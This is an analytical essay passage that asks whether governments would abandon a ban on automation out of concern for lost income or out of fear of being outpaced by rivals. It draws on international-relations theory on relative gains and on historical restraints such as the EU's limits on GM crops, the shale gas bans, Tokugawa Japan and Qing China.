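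Grieco called Powell's model constructive but said it leaves out other important reasons to mind a partner's larger gain (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, 1993).

Economic pressure could be one reason for a country to worry about being outpaced. Even if war between the two countries is unthinkable, a partner that has far outgrown the home country could threaten to end trade, because ending it would cost the partner almost nothing. This fits Powell's reasoning if we read "the cost of fighting" as the cost of using an advantage in any way.

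In a 1994 article, Powell argued that scholars had confused cause and effect, and that how much a state worries about relative gains depends on its security, for instance on whether attacking is easier than defending. A state's k would then vary with its circumstances, and automation could change it. If drones replaced soldiers, fewer of the attacker's people might die in an attack, and governments that had stopped worrying about their neighbours' growth might start again. But cheap drones could also help a defender, and the worry might then fade.

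### Snidal on the number of countries

Duncan Snidal (1991) argued that the fear of a partner's larger gain matters much less when there are many countries. Suppose a deal gives one country 10 and its partner 14. If they are the only two countries, the first falls behind by 4. If there are also nine countries outside the deal that gain nothing, the ten countries other than the first gain 1.4 on average, and the first moves ahead of that average by 8.6. Even a government that cared only about its rank would probably sign, especially if the partner could offer the same deal to another country.

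Keohane and Martin conclude from Snidal's work that relative gains are unlikely to have much effect on cooperation when more than two states are involved, or when the possible gains are large. This conclusion applies less well to automation than to an ordinary trade deal, because most of the partner's gain comes from its own machines and the home country can't get ahead by trading.

Adding more countries to the two-country model tests the argument. Suppose σ is 5 and home has ten trading partners, each the same size as home. One of them automates and expands tenfold. Home and the other nine partners each gain 10 percent, while the automated economy gains 596 percent. If home compares itself with the average of its ten partners, the gap outweighs its own gain only if k is above 0.18, compared with 0.05 in the two-country case.

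Each additional country helps less than the last. The automated economy becomes a smaller part of the world, so home fears it less but also gains less from cheap imports. The threshold never rises above 0.25, however many countries there are.

If all ten partners automate, the home country gains 55 percent, while each partner gains 880 percent. The threshold falls back to 0.07, almost as low as in a world of two countries. Snidal's argument is therefore more reassuring to a country that holds back along with most others than to one that holds back alone.

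It also fails if home cares much more about one country than about the rest. Being ahead of the world average won't do much to reassure a government with a hostile neighbour.

A project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes another exception, where many states cooperate to produce a public good, which outsiders can enjoy too. If two countries pay to develop a medicine and publish the recipe, everyone else benefits without paying. The two countries end up healthier but behind the others, so a government that minded this enough might not take part.

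Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. Snidal answered with a further proof that states worry less about relative gains as the number of states grows. The proof doesn't show whether governments actually compare themselves with the average country or with the one they fear most.

### Keohane on repeated dealings and institutions

Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) assumes, much as Waltz does, that states are selfish and that nobody can force them to keep their promises. Keohane argues that they can often cooperate anyway, because they expect to deal with each other again.

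The usual illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. In the version in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, each player loses 1 per round if both cooperate and 5 if both cheat, which adds up to 3 or 15 over three rounds. A government that expects many more rounds has a good reason not to cheat in this one, as long as the other side would retaliate.

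In Keohane's view, international institutions can make this easier by giving governments information about each other and making their promises more believable. Grieco reports that Keohane expected worries about relative gains to interfere only when states want things like status, which one country can have more of only if others have less.

By 1995 Keohane's position was more conditional. Keohane and Martin say that researchers should ask when relative gains matter, and that arguing about whether they matter is pointless. They mention the number of major powers and whether military technology favours attackers or defenders, much as Snidal and Powell would. They add that institutions can ease fears of unequal gains as well as of cheating, for instance by publishing what allies spend on their armed forces. A country that held back from automation might want inspectors to confirm that its partner's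 new factories were making cars and not missiles.

But automation weakens the argument from repeated dealings, which depends on each side having something to lose. After expanding a hundredfold, the partner would lose so little by ending trade that home could hardly punish it for breaking a promise. The blog post goes further, arguing that the prisoner's dilemma no longer applies once one player can eliminate the other.

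Countries can also make an unequal deal acceptable by paying the one that gains less. Grieco mentions that in the late 1960s Sweden offered to provide most of the money for a Nordic development bank, partly to attract Norway into a proposed economic union.

For both countries to have the same income after the tenfold expansion, the partner would have to pay Home 42 percent of what it earns. Even then, Home would have only half the income it could have had by automating.

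### Why either motive leads to automation

Home's government can accept the 38 percent gain, refuse it, or lift its ban on automation. If it lifted the ban and automated as successfully as its partner, both countries would gain 900 percent, with no gap between them. Relative gains look decisive if the choice is limited to the first two options, because a k of only 0.05 is enough to make home refuse.

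With Grieco's formula, the benefit of automating instead of abstaining is

(900 − 38) + k × 734

The home country's benefit from automating has two parts. The first is the gain it forgoes by holding back, 862 percentage points. The second is the value it places on closing the gap with its neighbours. Automating is better whether k, the weight on that gap, is zero or very large, so a government that cares only about its people's income and one that also fears its neighbours would both want to automate.

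At a k of 0.05, closing the gap makes up only about 4 percent of the total benefit. The fear of being outpaced counts for as much as the forgone gain only when k reaches about 1.2, and that threshold barely changes if the partner expands a hundredfold. In this model, power becomes the larger reason to automate only if a government is very worried about its partner.

The calculation leaves out the country's reasons for holding back, such as protecting jobs or avoiding accidents. Suppose the government values these at the equivalent of 900 points of income. It would then keep its ban if k were zero, because 900 is more than 862, but lift it if k were above about 0.05. So the fear of being outpaced could decide the matter despite being a small part of the total, but only in a country where the reasons for and against restraint were already nearly balanced.

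For the same reason, a government that drops its ban while its partners grow faster hasn't shown whether it wanted the gains for itself or objected to being outpaced. Hard bargaining over prices doesn't prove that a government cares about its rank either. When two countries divide a fixed sum, one can get more only if the other gets less, so even a government that didn't care about its rank would bargain hard for a larger share.

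### Where the two motives predict different things

The motives can be told apart only in situations where they would lead to different decisions. The table lists some of these.

| | If forgone income matters most | If lost power matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Who pushes for automation first | firms losing customers, consumers, finance ministries | armed forces, intelligence agencies, foreign ministries |
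| Which sectors come first | health care, building, shops, offices | weapons, chips, energy, AI research |
| A close ally automates | as much pressure as if a rival had done it | much less pressure than from a rival |
| Nobody else automates | strong pressure anyway | little pressure |
| A rival offers to hold back too | the ban is still expensive | the ban is much easier to keep |

Who pushes for automation is the easiest of these to observe, but people don't always give their real reasons. A furniture maker who wants robots to cut costs may well talk about national security because it sounds better than higher profits, and a general may talk about jobs. A more informative sign would be which groups keep pushing after the government has met their stated concern, for example by compensating the furniture maker for lost sales or exempting the armed forces from the ban.

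It is harder for a government to disguise which sectors it allows to automate, and that choice can indicate its motive. Cheap imports do little to lower the price of local services such as nurseries and building work, so a government that wanted to raise incomes would have good reason to allow automation there. A government that feared an attack could start with drones and chip factories, without automating nurseries.

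This test works best when the government expects danger soon. If it is preparing for a rivalry that may last fifty years, it will want a large economy to support its army, and may automate the nurseries too.

Allies provide a cleaner comparison. A country that abstains gives up the same income whether an ally or a rival automates. Grieco's k, however, should be lower for an ally, and in Powell's model an ally's growth causes no alarm if there is no chance that it will use force. If a government kept its ban for years while a large ally automated, then dropped it soon after a rival of the same size did so, concern about power would be a likelier explanation than lost income. The comparison is less clear if the ally has started to use its technology as leverage, as the United States did when it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models.

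The timing of automation also helps distinguish the two motives, because the forgone gain hardly depends on what other countries do. In the two-country model, the home country would gain 772 percent by automating alone, and it gives up 862 percentage points by abstaining once its partner has automated. A government that cared only about income would therefore have almost as much reason to automate before its partner as after, but the gap in power appears only when the partner automates.

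A government may hold back because it doubts that automation will work, then change its mind when it sees rich, well-run automated economies abroad. That would look like fear of being outpaced, even though the government had only learned how much income it was missing. It could learn this from an ally's success as well as a rival's, so it helps to consider both when the government changed course and whether the country it was responding to was an ally or a rival.

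A government's response to an offer of mutual restraint would help show which motive mattered more to it, even if both countries had strong reasons to automate. If home and its rival both held back, neither would fall behind the other, so a government worried mainly about power could keep its ban as long as it trusted the rival to do the same. The agreement would not help a government worried mainly about income, because its people would still be giving up most of what automation could bring them.

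## What has made states give up a technological restraint

No government has yet banned automation and then lifted the ban, but governments have held back from other technologies, sometimes while buying from countries that used them. If governments give up restraints because of lost income, they should give up the most expensive ones first. If they do so because they fear other countries, they should keep even an expensive restraint until a threat appears.

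### Modified crops and imported soy

Farmers in the European Union grow almost no genetically modified crops. The only one they may plant commercially is an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998, and most of it grows in Spain. Since 2015 member states have been able to ban even approved crops from their fields, and more than half quickly did so. Yet the EU imports about 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soy meal a year to feed its animals, most of it from modified plants.

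In *The Production and Price Impact of Biotech Corn, Canola, and Soybean Crops*, Brookes, Yu and colleagues (2010) estimated that soybeans would cost 9.6 percent more worldwide if farmers could no longer grow genetically modified varieties. At $400 a tonne, the lower price saves Europeans about $1.2 billion a year, or less than $3 each. But in *The impact of the EU regulatory constraint of transgenic crops on farm income*, Park, McFarlane and colleagues (2011) estimated that European farmers would earn between €443 million and €929 million more a year if the EU let them plant modified crops wherever it was profitable. Even the higher figure was less than 0.01 percent of the EU's GDP.

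A loss that small puts little pressure on a government. Europe also grows very little soy, so cheap imports drove few farmers out of business. Livestock farmers got cheap feed without any change in the law. A furniture maker who competes with automated factories abroad has much more reason to complain.

The EU has now loosened its rules for some gene-edited crops. In 2018 its highest court had ruled that gene-edited crops fall under the same law as older modified crops. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament approved a regulation that divides them into two categories, making one easier to sell and keeping strict rules for the more complex one, according to the EU Agri-Food Platform's *European Parliament adopts new rules on genomic techniques for plants* (2026). The rules will apply two years after the regulation enters into force, about thirty years after the EU approved its one modified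 maize.

The stated reasons were mostly economic, and nobody in the accounts cited here mentions a military rival. The European Parliament's official summary, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026), gives the aim as an innovative, resilient, sustainable and competitive farm and food sector. A supporter quoted in Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* named innovation, competitiveness and food security, and said that farmers had long wanted these tools.

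That fits the view that forgone income gradually weakens a restraint, but this restraint may instead have weakened because people had less to worry about, even if keeping it cost no more than before. Gene editing can produce changes that ordinary breeding might also have produced, so some people who opposed the older crops had less reason to oppose gene-edited ones.

### Shale gas and the 2022 energy crisis

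In 2011 France banned hydraulic fracturing, which releases gas by pumping water, sand and chemicals into rock. Germany banned it for shale in 2017, apart from a few test wells. Both countries still buy gas from the United States, where most gas comes from shale. In 2024 the United States supplied about 45 percent of the EU's liquefied gas imports.

Nobody knows how much income the bans cost, because nobody knows how much gas Europe's shale would yield. In Poland, which allowed drilling, the companies left after disappointing results. The American shale boom gives a rough idea of the possible gains. *Welfare and Distributional Implications of Shale Gas* (Hausman and Kellogg, 2015) estimated that by 2013 the boom had made American gas consumers and producers together $48 billion a year better off, or about 0.3 percent of US GDP, before counting environmental damage. Consumers gained $74 billion,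 and producers lost $26 billion because the price fell so far.

Europeans got less of this benefit because liquefying gas and shipping it across an ocean is expensive. The bans stayed in place even though gas cost about five times as much in Europe as in the United States in 2024, which left European chemical and steel companies at a disadvantage against American ones.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made gas supply a security problem. Germany and France kept their bans on fracking, and Germany hurried to build terminals for liquefied gas. Britain had stopped fracking in England in 2019 after drilling caused small earthquakes. Liz Truss's government lifted that moratorium in September 2022, citing energy security, and Rishi Sunak's government restored it about five weeks later.

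A security argument briefly ended Britain's restraint on fracking under Liz Truss. But many members of her party opposed fracking, and gas imports from a friendly country solved much of the problem the restraint had created. Imports would not solve the problem for a country worried about being outgrown, because they would come from the economy that was outgrowing it.

In both cases, the forgone gain was far smaller than what automation might bring. They are good evidence that a rich, fairly safe country can hold back for decades when it gives up little by doing so, but we can't infer from them what happens when it gives up a lot.

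### What isolation cost Japan

Japan lost much more by holding back from foreign technology. From 1639 its military rulers, the Tokugawa shoguns, banned travel abroad and almost all foreign trade. The Dutch could send one ship a year to an island in Nagasaki harbour, and a few Chinese ships came too. By the mid-1840s legal exports were worth little more than one American cent per person a year.

Meanwhile foreign goods were getting cheaper. Between the 1780s and 1840, the real price of British cotton cloth and yarn fell by three quarters and that of iron by three fifths. The Japanese still spun and wove by hand. Dutch traders told them about many of the new inventions, but the Japanese used very little of this knowledge.

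Bernhofen and Brown (2005), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, estimated how much income isolation was costing Japan just before it ended. They used the following limit:

gain from trade ≤ value of imports − value of exports, both at the prices before Japan opened

If Japan exports silk worth 5 at the prices before trade and gets cloth worth 13 at those same prices, opening to trade makes it richer by at most 8. The true gain is a little smaller, because silk becomes more expensive to produce as farmers plant more mulberry trees for their silkworms.

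Bernhofen and Brown found that trade would have raised Japan's real income by at most 8 to 9 percent. They had prices from 1851 to 1853 for goods that made up 96.5 percent of Japan's later exports and 61 percent of its imports, and they approximated the other prices. For quantities, they used trade between 1868 and 1875, adjusted back to the 1850s.

In an older estimate, the economist Richard Huber put Japan's gain from opening to trade as high as 65 percent. He looked mainly at prices, and Japan's terms of trade did rise about 2.8 times in the six years after it opened. But Japan was still trading fairly little, so the gain was much smaller than he estimated.

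The 8 percent figure is unusually relevant to a country that holds back from automation. Japan had not yet imported much foreign production technology in the years that Bernhofen and Brown studied, so they were measuring what a country with old methods could gain by trading with countries that had new ones. Japan would have gained some of this even without Britain's factories, since it was also well suited to growing silk and tea. The gain is large compared with what most countries got from China's boom, but very small compared with what Japan later gained by industrialising.

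### How Japan's restraint ended

In 1853 an American naval squadron under Commodore Matthew Perry sailed into Edo bay and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogun's government, which had seen Britain defeat China a decade earlier, gave in. Under a treaty of 1858, Japan opened to trade in July 1859. Western governments also made it accept very low tariffs, capped at 5 percent by 1866, and shelled the coast when local lords resisted.

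In a later summary of their work, Bernhofen and Brown describe Japan's opening as the forced imposition of open trade. The opening therefore doesn't show that Japan's rulers had changed their minds about income or power. The schools and railways they built next are better evidence, because no foreign government made them build those.

Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng (2017), in *Geopolitics and Asia's Little Divergence*, describe how quickly Japan modernised. The shogun's government began to modernise its navy and approved a plan for the first railway before rebels overthrew it in 1868. The rebels had campaigned against foreign influence, but once in power they copied the West faster than the shogun had. They abolished some 260 semi-independent domains, and between 1871 and 1873 introduced a national currency, a land tax, compulsory schooling and conscription.

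Many Japanese hated these reforms. Crowds burned or wrecked at least two thousand schools in the 1870s, nearly a tenth of the total, according to a draft of *Education and military rivalry* by Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues (2014). In some areas, a rumour spread that the government was draining people's blood and sending it to foreigners by telegraph. In 1877 thousands of samurai, who had lost their stipends and their right to carry swords, revolted. The government crushed the revolt and continued the reforms.

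Japan's leaders knew that schooling might make their subjects harder to rule, but they accepted the risk because they thought an ignorant population would be more dangerous. Kido Koin, one of the most influential of them, had concluded from visits abroad that mass schooling and conscription were sources of the West's economic and military power.

The timing suggests that fear mattered more than lost income. Isolation may have been costing Japan up to 8 or 9 percent of its income in the early 1850s, yet Japan kept the policy. Within twenty years of Perry's arrival, the government was remaking the country. Japan's leaders had been getting reports from the Dutch for generations and had done little about them, so learning how rich the West was seems unlikely to explain the change.

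They didn't separate the motives in what they said, because they wanted both "wealth and strength" and thought each required the other. A poor country couldn't afford a modern navy, and without military strength it couldn't set its own tariffs.

### Why China responded more slowly

A foreign threat is not enough by itself to end a restraint. China faced such a threat before Japan did, but reformed later. Britain defeated China in the First Opium War of 1839–42, and British and French troops defeated it again between 1856 and 1860. Russia took 600,000 square kilometres of its territory in 1858. The Qing dynasty, which ruled China until 1912, did not announce reforms as broad as Japan's until the early 1900s, about sixty years after its first defeat.

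China began to modernise in the 1860s with arsenals, shipyards, naval academies and schools for foreign languages. The government was worried mainly about attack, and most of this effort went into Western weapons and military technology. Conservative officials accused reformers of treason. In 1877 the authorities tore down China's first working railway, which was 14.5 kilometres long, amid local unrest. The political leadership began to consider a major overhaul only after Japan defeated China in 1895.

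Koyama and colleagues attribute the difference to China's size. In their model, a country is a line with a possible enemy at each end. A government's strength fades with distance from its capital, and each additional unit of strength costs more than the last. As an invented example, suppose stopping an attack takes a strength of 9 at the frontier, strength falls by 1 for each unit of distance, and a government costs 50 plus the square of its strength.

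| Distance from the centre to each frontier | Cost of one central government | Cost of two regional governments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 262 |
| 4 | 219 | 262 |
| 9 | 374 | 262 |

A threat from both sides pushes a small country to unite, because one government can defend both frontiers cheaply. In a large country, it is cheaper to let each region defend itself. Japan, which had been divided, became centralised, while China moved away from centralised rule by giving more power to its provinces.

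This affected reform as well as defence. Japan had a single government, which could build schools and railways and run an army with little conflict between them. In China, the provinces were better placed to build local schools and roads, but those with their own money and troops might not help defend the rest of the country. The court hesitated between giving them power and taking it back.

Koyama and colleagues expect the smallest states to collapse under such a threat, as Korea and Vietnam did when they lost their independence. They expect medium-sized states to reform most eagerly. They built the model to explain Japan and China, so its fit with those two cases is weak evidence for it. Other researchers give more weight to culture and ideology. Distance also matters less now that a government can send orders instantly.

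Still, China's experience suggests that a government that feels threatened gives up a restraint only if the people in power believe reform is less dangerous than staying as they are. They must also be able to carry out the reform.

### Two centuries of technology adoption

Two countries are too few to establish a pattern. Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* tests whether countries adopt new technology faster when several states are strong than when a few hold most of the power. It uses data on twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008.

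In one model, a government hears from firms that would lose from a new technology and consumers who would gain, and it knows it may end up in a dispute with another country. A little more technology might decide a dispute between closely matched countries, so their governments have more reason to overrule the firms that object. When countries differ greatly in strength, the weaker side backs down in most disputes, and a little more technology wouldn't change the result.

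Milner and Solstad measured how concentrated power was in each year with an existing index:

concentration = √[(sum of squared shares − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

Each country's share is the average of its shares of the world's population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, steel production and energy use, and n is the number of countries. The index is 0 if all countries are equally strong and 1 if one country has everything. Over these two centuries it ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

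When the index is one standard deviation below average, the use of new technologies grows by about 5.6 percent a year instead of 4.3 percent. Over ten years, use per head would rise by about 75 percent instead of 53 percent. The relationship is about a fifth stronger when Milner and Solstad leave out televisions and cash machines, the two technologies least useful in a conflict. This small check suggests that security concerns help explain the relationship.

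The evidence is weaker than the more than 80,000 observations suggest. Every country has the same value of the index in a given year, so there are really only 188 years to compare, and anything else that changed around the world at the same time could be responsible for the effect. When Milner and Solstad allow for the spread of democracy, the worldwide effect shrinks by about a third. They also find that changes in concentration tend to come before changes in adoption rather than after them, though they accept that cause and effect will always be hard to separate here.

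Their example of Sweden's railways makes the mechanism more believable. For more than 25 years the Swedish parliament had debated and rejected state money for railways, and private schemes in the 1840s had failed. Landowners feared the political effects of industry, and some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. After the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, the parliament soon agreed to pay for the main lines. By the early 1870s these lines took almost 15 percent of the government's revenue.

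The Swedes had known for years that railways could move troops, so the war only made the matter feel more urgent. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later became finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. But railways also cut the cost of moving freight by more than half, and a politician who wanted them for trade would have had good reason to stress defence during a European war.

If one automated economy came to hold most of the world's power, the index would rise far above anything in the data, and the results imply that other countries would then adopt technology more slowly. One possible reason, based on Milner and Solstad's model, is that a country too far behind gains little security by catching up halfway. Fear of being outpaced might therefore put the most pressure on countries early on, while catching up still looks possible.

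### Rivals and schools

Mass schooling is like a technology that a ruler may hold back for domestic reasons, as Japan's leaders considered doing. In a 2014 draft, Aghion, Jaravel, Persson and Rouzet tested whether military rivalry changes that decision by comparing each of 137 countries with itself over time between 1830 and 2001. They counted a country as having a rival if its leaders saw another state as a competitor, an enemy and a possible military threat.

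Having a rival is associated with about 55 more primary school pupils per 10,000 inhabitants, which is about 5 percent of the average of 1,054. It is also associated with faster growth in the length of paved roads, by almost 2 percentage points.

A nationalist government might both build schools and pick fights, in which case the rivalry wouldn't be the cause of the schooling. To get around this, the draft looks at whether a country's neighbours had rivalries that it had no part in, since a tense neighbourhood makes a country more likely to have a rival of its own. This method gives an effect of 837 pupils per 10,000, or about 80 percent of the average, which is hard to believe. Neighbours' rivalries probably affect schooling in other ways too. The method also leaves out Western Europe and the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, and doesn't work well when they are included.

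The effect depends heavily on the type of government. On a scale from −10 for the most autocratic to 10 for the most democratic, the draft's estimates imply

extra pupils per 10,000 = 94 + 22 × democracy score

A fully democratic country with a rival has over 300 more pupils per 10,000 than it would without one. Below a democracy score of about −4, rivalry is associated with fewer pupils. Meiji Japan was an autocracy that expanded its schools enormously, so the draft's clearest historical example doesn't fit its statistical pattern.

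In their published 2019 version, Aghion and colleagues say more cautiously that investment in education is "associated with" military threats. Even a loose association suggests that a government may still be thinking about its rivals even if it automates clinics and building sites first.

### When a partner's growth brings countries closer

The historical record suggests that governments react to being outpaced by trying to catch up. Kleinman and colleagues studied a different reaction, asking whether a country moves closer politically to a partner when that partner's growth makes the country richer.

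Researchers measured how much each country's real income depended on Chinese productivity in 1980 and in 2010, and compared this with how similarly the country and China voted in the UN General Assembly. Among 119 countries, those whose income had become one standard deviation more dependent on China's growth moved 0.26 standard deviations closer to China in their votes. The tendency is clear but accounts for less than 5 percent of the differences between countries.

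Countries might have traded more with China because they already liked its politics. To account for this, Kleinman and colleagues calculated how dependent on China each country would have become if Chinese productivity had doubled in 1980 and nothing else had changed. Using only this part of the increase in dependence, they find an effect about twice as large.

Another test uses the cost of air transport, which fell by a factor of ten between 1955 and 2004. This helped trade most between countries with a short flight but a long sea route between them. When a country's income became one standard deviation more dependent on a partner for this reason, the two countries' voting became 0.094 standard deviations more similar. The pattern also appears in formal alliances and in whether countries see each other as rivals.

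China grew much faster than nearly all its trading partners in those years, and the ones that gained most from its growth moved closer to it. This counts against the view that countries turn against a partner that outgrows them. A country that gets cheap goods from an automated economy might likewise become friendlier to it and feel less need to catch up.

But the study compares countries that gained more with countries that gained less. If China's rise made every government a little more nervous, that shared fear would not show up in the comparison. A government that votes with a trading partner also may not feel safe. It may only be afraid of losing the trade, as in Hirschman's account. And a UN vote commits a government to little, so it could vote with China and still approve a new missile factory.

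### Whether voters mind a partner's larger gain

Governments also have to think about voters, who may not judge a trade deal only by its effect on their own income. In *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, Mutz and Kim (2017) asked Americans about trade policies and varied who would gain or lose from them. Respondents cared much more about gains to Americans than about gains to foreigners. Some, especially those who saw the world as a competition between countries, even preferred a policy that helped Americans and hurt the trading partner to one that helped both.

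*Public Opinion on Geopolitics and Trade* (Carnegie and Gaikwad, 2022) reports experiments in the United States and India in which people supported trade with allies more than trade with adversaries. This matches the theory that countries worry more about a rival's gains than an ally's.

These experiments show that some voters will give up a shared gain to stay ahead, and that a politician could win support by appealing to them. They are less useful for predicting pressure to lift a ban. A person answering a survey loses nothing by rejecting an imaginary trade deal, whereas someone whose phone or medicine doubled in price might soon change their mind. The questions are also about trade, so they don't show whether a voter who dislikes a rival's gains would want less trade, more automation at home, or both. Less trade and more automation have very different effects on income.

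### What national AI strategies give as reasons

Recent AI strategies come closest to stating directly why governments want to adopt the technology. Britain's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, from January 2025, is mostly about economic growth and better public services, though it also argues that Britain needs AI companies of its own. The EU's *Apply AI* strategy, from October 2025, aims for both competitiveness and "technological sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign technology. It covers health care, farming and manufacturing, but also defence.

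China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 deals mainly with research, industry, consumer goods and public services. It aims for more than 70 percent penetration of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The American plan of July 2025 focuses more on rivals. Its title begins *Winning the Race*, and in the preface President Trump calls unchallenged technological dominance a matter of national security. The plan also promises growth and better jobs. In January 2026 the American defence department issued its own strategy for making the armed forces "AI-first".

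If we took these documents at their word, prosperity would be the main reason in Britain and China, Europe would want both prosperity and independence, and the United States would care most about staying ahead. It is a little strange that the United States talks the most about losing its lead when it is already ahead.

There are reasons to doubt the motives that governments state in their strategies. Most strategies cite both growth and security, because adding a second reason does no harm and may win over another ministry or a few more members of parliament. The stated motives also depend on which department writes the document. A business ministry will write about growth and a defence ministry about threats, even if they serve the same government and want the same data centres.

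The words governments use can leave their motives unclear. A government that wants to be "competitive" may want higher incomes or to avoid falling behind, and "sovereignty" can mean cheaper services at home or protection from blackmail. Governments also have good reason to keep military plans out of public documents.

Above all, none of these governments was lifting a ban on automation. In their strategies, they explain why they want to promote something they already allow, which is a much easier decision than giving up a restraint that people fought for. Records of private cabinet discussions would be better evidence.
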